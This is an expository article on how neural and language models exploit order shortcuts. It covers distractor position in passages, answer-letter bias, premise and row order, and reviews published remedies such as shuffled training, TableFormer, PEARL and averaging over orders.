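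Jia and Liang also tried to fix the problem by training BiDAF on the original passages and on passages with distractors at the end. This raised its score on that kind of distractor from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they put the distractors at the start and used different invented answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without retraining. They suggest it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual invented answers, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person.

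Their second test changed both the distractor's position and the invented answers, so it can't show which mattered more. Wang and Bansal separated the two changes. After similar retraining, their model scored 79.55% with the distractor at the end, 51.96% with it at the start, and 46.85% when the invented answers changed as well. Moving the distractor lowered the score by 27.6 points, and changing the invented answers lowered it by another 5.1. They also trained versions of the model with the distractor in other positions.

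| Place of the distractor in training | Tested with it at the start | Tested with it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 79.81% | 60.22% |
| End | 51.96% | 79.54% |
| Middle | 74.33% | 74.74% |
| Random | 77.38% | 76.33% |

The attempted remedy created this order shortcut. In the retraining data, the model could tell which sentence to avoid from the distractor's position, and random placement removed that clue.

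The retrained model can't simply have ignored the last sentence, though. Its score on unaltered passages fell only from 84.65% to 83.76%, and it would have missed every question whose answer is in the last sentence. A narrower rule fits these scores better, such as ignoring the last sentence when an earlier one also matches the question, but neither paper tests this. The model also scored higher with the distractor at the start than it had before retraining (51.96% against 41.46%), so it had learned something that didn't depend on position.

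### Answer options

Position can help a model on a multiple-choice test only if the correct answer appears in some positions more often than in others. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the correct answers in MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, are spread evenly over the four letters. Yet Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that accuracy changed greatly when they moved all the correct answers to the same letter.

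| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

A simple calculation, which isn't in the paper, helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share a of the questions and otherwise guesses, choosing letter j with probability bⱼ. Its accuracy with all the answers at j is then

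a + (1 − a)bⱼ.

For llama-30B, this gives a of about 0.38, and when the model guesses, it picks A 49% of the time, B 26%, C 20% and D 5%. On a balanced set of questions, such a model would choose A, B, C and D about 40%, 26%, 22% and 13% of the time. Zheng and colleagues observed 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% on a balanced sample. The predicted shares match these only roughly, but they fall in the same order, so much of the effect could come from guessing.

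The formula also shows why a preference for one answer letter isn't an order shortcut. Averaged over the four letters, accuracy is a + (1 − a)/4, whichever letter the model defaults to. On balanced questions, always guessing A does no better than guessing at random, so training on them wouldn't reward the habit. Training does reward choosing the first row of a table, because the answer is often there.

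Zheng and colleagues considered whether models prefer certain option letters because those letters were correct more often in the training data. But llama models of different sizes, trained on the same data, showed no consistent preference, which counts against a simple explanation based on training data. Worked examples in the prompt could also change a model's preference, as with llama-30B, which avoided C when given no examples and favoured it when given five.

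Much of the preference was for the option's letter rather than its position. With gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when the researchers shuffled the letters, so that B could label the first or last option, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. Some other models, including llama-30B, still had a clear preference for certain positions after the letters were removed. Removing the letters also changed how the models had to answer, with gpt-3.5-turbo writing out the whole option, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the letters' effect.

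For the open models, Zheng and colleagues took the most probable letter as the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions scoring a model by its first token, because newer models often give more nuanced answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a finding that when a model's written answer disagrees with its most probable letter, the written answer is less sensitive to the order of the options. Part of the measured preference may therefore come from the scoring method.

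Answer position can become a shortcut when the correct answers aren't spread evenly across positions. *Maya a1* (2026) notes that datasets of multiple-choice reading questions were often built in ways that made the answer's position informative for the older models trained on them. The experiment by Duzan and Cooper Stickland described earlier created the same situation inside a prompt, using worked examples whose correct answers were all in one position.

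Multiple-choice tests also contain shortcuts unrelated to order. In RACE, a set of reading questions, Shinoda and colleagues found that options containing the word "and" were correct unusually often. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models only the answer options from 400 legal questions and moved the correct option through all four positions. Average accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of accuracy with the original order. The models were therefore recognising something in the options' wording, which shuffling the options does not prevent.

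### Newer models and answer options

The guessing formula predicts a smaller effect for models that know more of the answers, and recent results mostly fit this prediction. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on the performance of eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on a law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly in the original order, so it probably guessed on few of them.

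Comparing accuracy before and after a random shuffle is a weak test of whether a model favours one answer letter. llama-30B's accuracy varied by 27 points depending on which of the four positions held the correct answer, but its average over those positions was 53.4%, almost the same as its original 53.1%. Ku also checked how often the models chose each letter, which is a better test.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) used questions about military escalation and shuffled their five options separately for every run. Claude picked the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected from a model with no position preference. The difference is statistically clear but small.

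*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models that choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. A small model, Phi-3.5, chose option A 4.25 percentage points more often than A was correct, and option F 7.51 points less often. GPT-5.6 Sol still had some bias against the last option, but its excess for A was too small to distinguish from zero.

An overall score can also hide changes on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias in which one option was "unknown". Using one option order instead of averaging over three changed the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the option order changed.

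*Bits or permutations?* gives a formula that separates a model's sensitivity to option order from its preference for particular letters. When every option appears equally often in every position, the difference in how often the model chooses each letter equals the share of questions on which its choice changes, multiplied by how strongly those changing choices favour particular letters. A model can therefore change many answers without having a favourite letter, if the changing choices are spread evenly across the letters.

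The same paper cites a study in which Tamba could detect position bias in four commercial models only when their accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The guessing explanation fits the upper limit, since a model that is nearly always right makes few guesses, but it doesn't fit the lower one. Llama-30B also showed a strong preference at 53.1% accuracy, which is below that lower limit.

### Premises

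The order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them. "If A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" imply C in any order. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could prove such conclusions with the rules in different orders. The rules used invented words, as in "If fum, then wozz", so the models couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject.

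They described each order by its Kendall tau, which compares it with the order in which a proof uses the rules:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 when the prompt lists the rules in the order the proof uses them, and −1 when it lists them in reverse. If a proof uses rules 1, 2 and 3 in that order and the prompt lists them as 1, 3, 2, two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The next table shows how often the models wrote a completely valid proof on problems with 12 rules, all of them necessary.

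| Model | τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every conclusion in these problems follows from the premises, and a model gets credit only for a valid proof, so it can't succeed by naming the rule in a particular position, such as first or last. The effect of premise order therefore isn't an order shortcut like those for tables and passages.

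The order of the rules affects how much searching a proof needs. A reader who goes through a chain of rules from top to bottom, applying each rule as soon as its condition holds, needs only one pass if the rules are in proof order. In reverse order, each pass allows only one step, so 12 rules take 12 passes. In general, the reader needs one pass, plus another each time the proof's next rule is higher up the list. PaLM 2-L's results follow this pattern, with accuracy falling as τ falls.

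GPT-4-turbo did better with the reverse order than with τ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reverse order suits working backwards from the conclusion to the rule that produces it, and then to that rule's condition. The scores come from 200 problems per order, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

The errors suggest that the models tended to apply rules in the order listed. When the next rule's condition didn't hold yet, they often generated an unsupported fact that satisfied it. Such errors appeared in 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's responses at τ = 1 and 30.0% at τ = −1.

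### Stories told out of order

Chen and colleagues also rearranged sentences in school mathematics problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills and, after getting home, uses half of the remaining bills to pay for something. He then triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The rearranged text mentions only after this that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The correct calculation subtracts those 10 from the original 50, leaving 40. The payment leaves 20 bills, worth $400, and tripling that gives $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. The paper prints a response that subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gives 290.

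Following the order of the sentences usually works in such problems because people tend to tell events in the order they happened. This habit resembles an order shortcut more closely than the logic results do, since it would give right answers on ordinary problems and fail when the order changes. However, it determines the next step of the calculation, not the answer itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that models might have learned this preference from their training text, or that it might come from generating text from left to right, but their experiments don't separate these causes.

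On 220 rearranged problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary rearrangement, because the researchers went through possible orders until one made a model fail, then used that order if the correct answer stayed the same.

### Newer reasoning models and premises

Results for newer models differ by task. When *RiddleBench* (2025) shuffled the clues in puzzles, the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, fell from 42.47% to 35.77% on family-relation puzzles and from 17.66% to 13.97% on seating puzzles. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that order had a statistically significant effect on all its types of logic problem, but random order helped on one type. The paper suggests that shuffling separated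 related statements that had misled the models when adjacent.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. A rewrite might turn "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A". For these models and problems, wording affected accuracy much more than order did.

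The direction of the effect can also depend on the model. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pairs of premises, one general and one about a specific case. In one kind of inference, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced human-like fallacies in most models. If all these models had learned the same rule about order, the effects should agree more. The results fit better with the explanation that order changes how each model processes the premises, though different models could also have learned different rules.

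A model doesn't have to ignore order internally to give the same answer in every order. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of facts such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for values such as G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao averaged each model's internal activity over the prompt and calculated

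signal-to-noise ratio = variation between orders / variation between problems in the same order.

A higher ratio means that the model represents the different orders more distinctly. More accurate models tended to have higher ratios, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. The 0.62 correlation, from the version with the longest chains, was no longer statistically significant after allowing for model size. Tao warns that the correlations don't show that keeping track of order improves reasoning. But they make it risky to infer that a model's answers depend on a shortcut just because the model is internally sensitive to order.

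## What makes a model carry out the operation instead?

Researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the training data, the model's architecture, and how tables are presented to the trained model. Some of these changes make order shortcuts useless or even impossible, but none guarantees that the model carries out the intended operation, because it can still use shortcuts that don't depend on order.

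### Better programs to learn from

In 2017, Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner built a neural parser that learned from a list of programs for each training question, all of which returned the right answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues trained this parser themselves, and it correctly answered 43.3% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions. The previous best single model had scored 34.8%.

Mudrakarta and colleagues expected the parser to choose some spurious programs, because its published description didn't mention removing them from the lists. But the programs it chose were mostly sound. They then looked at the lists and learned from Panupong Pasupat that his filter, which uses fictitious tables, had already been applied to them. The parser's designers may have downloaded the lists without noticing that they were filtered, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did at first.

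When Mudrakarta and colleagues retrained the parser on unfiltered lists with the same settings, accuracy fell to 36.3%. So 7 points of the parser's 8.5-point lead over the earlier model depended on the filter. They consider the parser's design essential to the improvement too, and they note that new settings might recover a little of the lost accuracy.

The gain provides good evidence that spurious programs harm training, but little evidence about order shortcuts. The filter can't remove the first-row program when the gold counts are strictly sorted, because the counts stay sorted in its fictitious tables. The test tables also had their usual order, so a parser that learned this shortcut would have scored well.

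Running each program on copies of the original table with the rows shuffled, and discarding any program whose answer changes, might catch the first-row program with less work. This needs no new labels, because when the question doesn't depend on row order, shuffling leaves the right answer unchanged. With four nations and no Total row, the first-row program would pass one shuffle a quarter of the time and five shuffles once in 1,024 attempts. This suggestion follows from how the filter works and is not a published result.

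### Shuffled tables in training

Shuffling the training tables makes the first-row rule less reliable. Suppose a table has ten rows with the answer at the top, and a model trains equally often on the original and on k shuffled copies. The answer is then in the top row in a share

f = (1 + k/10)/(k + 1)

of the training examples. One shuffled copy lowers f from 1 to 0.55, and four copies lower it to 0.28. In the earlier calculation for Neural Programmer, the shortcut survived only while f was higher than the model's chance of success when it compared values. If that chance is 0.6, a single copy is enough to remove the shortcut.

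*TableFormer* includes an experiment of this kind with TAPAS on the SQA dataset. The researchers added between 1 and 16 versions of each training table with both rows and columns shuffled. "Flips" are the share of questions on which shuffling the test table changed the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Shuffled versions in training | Original test tables | Shuffled test tables | Flips |
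|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 57.4% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 64.6% | 64.5% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 65.1% | 65.0% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 64.3% | 7.2% |
| 16 | 62.4% | 62.2% | 7.0% |

Without shuffled training tables, about 8.9% of answers went from right to wrong and 5.1% from wrong to right. With one shuffled version, each kind of change affected roughly 5% of answers. The original order no longer helped the model, as we would expect if it had stopped using order shortcuts, but many of its answers still depended on the order. The figures cover all question types, so they don't directly show what happened to superlatives.

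Shuffling doesn't change the facts or the correct answer, so a model can still memorise "Norway" or rely on an accidental match between columns, as the program that picks the longest time does for the athletics table. Exposing these shortcuts requires training examples in which the facts and the answer change.

### Examples with a different answer

In *Hypothetical Training for Robust Machine Reading Comprehension of Tabular Context*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) edited values in financial tables so that the correct answer changed. They report that a model's F1 score fell from 74.9 on ordinary data to 40.0 on this stress test. Their introduction illustrates the problem with an order shortcut, that entries in the first column are more likely to be the answer. But the stress test doesn't move any columns.

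In one example, net sales in America were $259,105 in 2018 and $274,056 in 2017, and the model must say which year was higher. Changing the 2017 figure to $150,000 changes the answer from 2017 to 2018. The 2018 column comes first, so a model that always picks the first column would go from wrong to right. The fall to 40.0 could therefore reflect any habit that ignores the values, such as giving a common year or a remembered answer, and doesn't measure order shortcuts in particular. The two scores also come from different sets of questions, and the ordinary data included "what if" questions, which this model hadn't trained on.

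Editing a table consistently takes a lot of work. If Canada's gold medals rise from 7 to 12, its total must also rise from 22 to 27. In a financial table, changing the revenue also changes the net profit. When Li and colleagues expanded the training data with 220 tables that lacked these corrections, the model's F1 score on the stress test fell from 38.5 to 31.1 for questions that compare sums and from 40.2 to 37.3 for the rest.

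That result is a reason for caution about a proposal by Mudrakarta and colleagues, which they didn't test, to add fictitious tables to the training data of models like Neural Programmer. Each column in a fictitious table is redrawn separately, so the tables would often contain the same kind of inconsistency.

Li and colleagues instead changed the question and not the table. For the medal table, the question would be "Which nation would have won the most gold medals if Canada had won 12?" The answer is Canada, although Norway is still in the first row. They trained the model on pairs of such questions, one in which the answer changes and one in which it stays the same.

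Their method also compares two directions in the model's internal representation. One is the difference between the two hypothetical questions, and the other is the gradient that would move the original question towards the changed answer. Training penalises the model by

1 − cos(gradient, difference),

which is 0 when the directions match. This is meant to teach the model which difference in meaning should change the answer. The table gives F1 scores, including those on MultiHiertt, a separate financial dataset.

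| Training method | Ordinary data | Edited tables | MultiHiertt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 74.9 | 40.0 | 12.8 |
| Hypothetical questions added | 79.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| Hypothetical questions and matched directions | 79.2 | 46.0 | 18.5 |

More than half of the improvement on edited tables came from adding the questions. Five other methods of reducing shortcuts scored about the same as adding the questions, between 42.9 and 43.7. One of these, CF-VQA, tries to correct for the bias that comes from the table and text alone. The best method still scored 33 points lower than it did on ordinary data. Many of the questions ask which year was larger, which makes this test more relevant to superlatives than most, but the scores don't separate these questions from the rest.

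### Marking the cells to compare

Another remedy is to tell the model which cells the answer depends on. Cho and colleagues trained a network called Neural Operator on labels marking these cells as well as on the correct answers. During training, the network gives each cell a probability of being relevant. One part of the training error compares these probabilities with the labels, and the other compares the network's final answer with the correct one.

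For "what is the largest number of gold medals?", the marks would cover 10, 7, 4 and 1, but not the total of 22. A model that selected only the top cell would be penalised for missing the other three. If it selected all four, the correct answer, 10, would also help identify the operation, because only the maximum gives 10. The minimum is 1, the average 5.5, the count 4, the sum 22 and the range 9.

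When trained with the marks, Neural Operator answered 80.3% of the baseball questions described earlier correctly and selected exactly the right cells for 72.3%. The marks had raised these figures by 47.1% and 107.8% in relative terms, so the model must have scored about 54.6% and 34.8% without them. Without the marks, at least 36% of its right answers came from the wrong cells, compared with about 10% with them.

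The marks also raised the accuracy of an older model, Neural Enquirer, from 13.3% to about 22%. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend entirely on Neural Operator's design.

Marking cells takes human effort, but less skill than writing a database query. Cho and colleagues also produced marks automatically for an existing dataset by removing the final calculation from its SQL queries, so that a query for a sum returned the cells to add up. They included questions about maxima and minima, but didn't report separate results for these or shuffle any rows. The part of Neural Operator that scores rows receives them as one list in table order, so it could still learn to favour certain positions.

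### A network that ignores row order

TableFormer avoids order shortcuts by removing the information they depend on. *TableFormer* illustrates the problem with a table and the question "Of all song lengths, which one is the longest?"

| Title | Length |
|---|---|
| Screwed Up | 5:02 |
| Ghetto Queen | 5:00 |

TAPAS answered 5:00, but when the researchers moved the first row to the end, it answered 5:02. It picked the bottom row both times, and the researchers suggest that it had learned from its training data to prefer lengths near the end of a table. The example fits an order shortcut well and involves a superlative, but it is only one question.

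TAPAS receives a row number, a column number and an overall position for each token. TableFormer has no row or column numbers, and its position count restarts in every cell. To show which cells belong together, it uses 13 types of relation, such as "same row" and "cell to column header". Each relation has a learned number that the network adds to its attention score:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(relation between i and j),

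where the first part measures how well tokens i and j match. For instance, if two cells match a token equally well and "same row" adds 1 to one of them, that cell gets 73% of the attention and the other gets 27%.

Norway and its 10 medals stay in the same row wherever that row appears in the table. Shuffling the rows therefore changes none of the scores, and the model selects the same cell. This means the model can't learn to "take the first row", even if that rule would be useful in training.

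On SQA, the smaller version of TableFormer scored 66.7% both before and after shuffling. Across four versions of the model, at most 0.2% of answers flipped, compared with 10.8% to 15.1% for TAPAS. The few remaining changes came from tables with identical columns, where TableFormer picked one at random.

Removing position information from TAPAS lowered its accuracy on development questions from 57.6% to 29.1%, so hiding the order isn't enough by itself. TableFormer's accuracy barely changed without that information, but removing its "same row" relation lowered it from 62.1% to 32.1%.

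The relations add little to the size of the model, but training takes about 20% longer. TableFormer also can't answer questions such as "which one is at the top of the table?" The researchers found only 4 such questions among 1,800 in SQA.

A model that gives the same answer in every order can still be wrong. In RobuT, TableFormer was the most stable model when the rows were shuffled, but it was no more accurate on the shuffled tables than OmniTab. TableFormer can also use shortcuts based on values or wording. Like TAPAS, it receives the rank of each number within its column, so part of the comparison needed for a superlative question is done before the network runs. These ranks are useful and don't depend on row order, but because the model has them, a correct answer doesn't prove that the network compared the values itself.

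Similar ideas can work with language models. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a separate encoder for tables. On a test of table structure, the model's answers were more consistent after shuffling than those of models that received only text.

### Training a language model on difficult orders

Ordinary training on table questions doesn't seem to make language models robust to shuffling. Dong and colleagues tested TableLLM-8B, which was trained specifically for such questions. One random shuffle of the rows and columns lowered its score on WikiTableQuestions from 0.33 to 0.23, a relative loss of 30%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 33%.

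Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, train a model on the orders it finds hardest. A second, smaller network proposes a difficult order for each training example, using the same Sinkhorn method as Dong and colleagues' attack. The language model then learns to answer correctly in that order, and the two networks continue to train against each other. In simplified form, the aim is

min over model parameters of [max over orders of the training error].

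Randomly shuffling the four-nation medal table still puts Norway, the correct answer, in the first row a quarter of the time. The hardest order for a model that picks the first row would always put another nation there, so the shortcut would never earn a reward.

PEARL was tested on the order of worked examples in a prompt, not on tables. Reordering the examples had a large effect on LLaMA-3-8B. On one of two tasks, the worst order at least halved the score relative to the average order for more than 80% of the samples. Training with PEARL improved both average and worst-case performance on new tasks, with gains of 24% to 40% when prompts had many more examples than in training. These results make the method promising for tables, but they don't show that it would prevent a model from taking the first row.

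PEARL needs more computation during training but adds none when the model answers questions, because the second network is no longer needed. Dong and colleagues suggest using their own attack in a similar way, but haven't tested this. Their attack takes 10 seconds per question, so one pass through the roughly 14,000 WikiTableQuestions training questions would take about 39 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the training itself. A weaker version that takes 3 seconds per question would need about 12 hours.

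### Averaging over several orders

Someone who can't retrain a model can ask it the same question with the table's rows in several orders and combine the answers. Repeating the question with the rows in the same order is not enough. If Norway has the most medals and is also in the first row, a model that compares the medal counts and a model that takes the first row will both answer "Norway" every time.

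Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, prove this point in general. No amount of repeated sampling from one version of an input can replace testing other versions, because two models can behave identically on that version and differently on the rest. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a random set of orders satisfies

error ≤ (8/3) × √(log(N/δ)/m) × variation between orders,

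where N is the number of possible orders, m the number tried, and the error is the typical distance from the average over all N orders. A table with ten rows has about 3.6 million orders. With δ = 0.05, this formula requires 515 of them to guarantee that the error is at most half the original variation. That guarantee covers every model and question at once. For one particular model and question, the typical error falls with the square root of the number of random orders, so four are enough to halve it.

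Tahmasebi and Weber tested four language models and found that changing the input gave better accuracy than repeated sampling for the same number of runs whenever the answer depended on how the input was written. The tasks were graph problems, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on superlative questions about tables is unknown. Changing the input also takes a lot of computation, since each additional order requires another run of the model.

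Averaging answers over input orders helps only if the model sometimes uses the right method. Suppose a model compares the four nations' medals in 30% of its runs and takes the first row in the other 70%. Norway, the correct answer, then gets 30% + 70%/4 = 47.5% of the votes and each other nation gets 17.5%, so Norway wins. But if the model always takes the first row, every nation gets 25%. Averaging then removes the advantage the model had from the sorted table, but the model still can't compare medals.

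It can also make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. *Bits or permutations?* cites a finding that averaging an order with its reversal mainly reduced the number of changed answers, partly because the model kept choosing the same wrong option. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often a model gives the same answer in every order separately from how often it gives the correct answer in every order. A model that always answered "Canada" to the medal question would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

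### Sorting the rows first

Sorting every table before the model reads it also gives consistent answers, with less computation. Liu and colleagues do this with a method called NORM. GPT-3.5 first decides whether the headings are in the top row or the first column. NORM then rearranges the table if necessary and sorts the rows. On unshuffled tables, NORM slightly lowered the accuracy of text reasoning, from 59.50% to 58.66%, a difference of seven questions.

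If the sorting rule breaks every tie the same way, the original table and any shuffled copy become identical before the model reads them. A shuffle test will then show no order sensitivity, even if the model always takes the first row. The next table shows what that model would answer under different sorting rules.

| Sorting rule | Compare the counts | Take the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Most gold medals first | Norway | Norway |
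| Fewest gold medals first | Norway | Chile |
| Alphabetical by nation | Norway | Canada |

Sorting the table by gold medals hides the shortcut especially well. If Canada's count changes to 12, the sorting step moves Canada to the top, so the first-row rule still gives the right answer without the model comparing any counts. The rule would fail on a question about silver medals if another nation led in silver, but it would give the same wrong answer however the table was shuffled before sorting. To find out what the model has learned, researchers need to test it without the sorting step or ask about columns that the table isn't sorted by.

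### Running code on a cleaned table

Code that a language model writes can still take the first row, and a Total row can spoil even a sensible comparison.

*NormTab* (2024) uses a language model to clean each table once, before anyone asks questions. The model standardises dates and numbers and deals with summary rows at the bottom. In a check of 100 tables, half from WikiTableQuestions, it handled the summary rows with 100% accuracy. A language model then writes an SQL query for each question, given the table's title, column names and a few example rows.

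Cleaning adds computation for each table, but it may take less than sampling many answers. Sampling six answers to each of ten questions would require 60 responses, whereas the cleaned table can serve all ten. This comparison doesn't show how often the queries contain order shortcuts. The example rows also give the model some information about row order.

Cleaning the medal table by removing the Total row would remove one advantage of the shortcut, because sorting by gold medals and keeping the first result would then return Norway in every row order. If the model skips the sort and takes the first row, anyone who reads the query can see the mistake.
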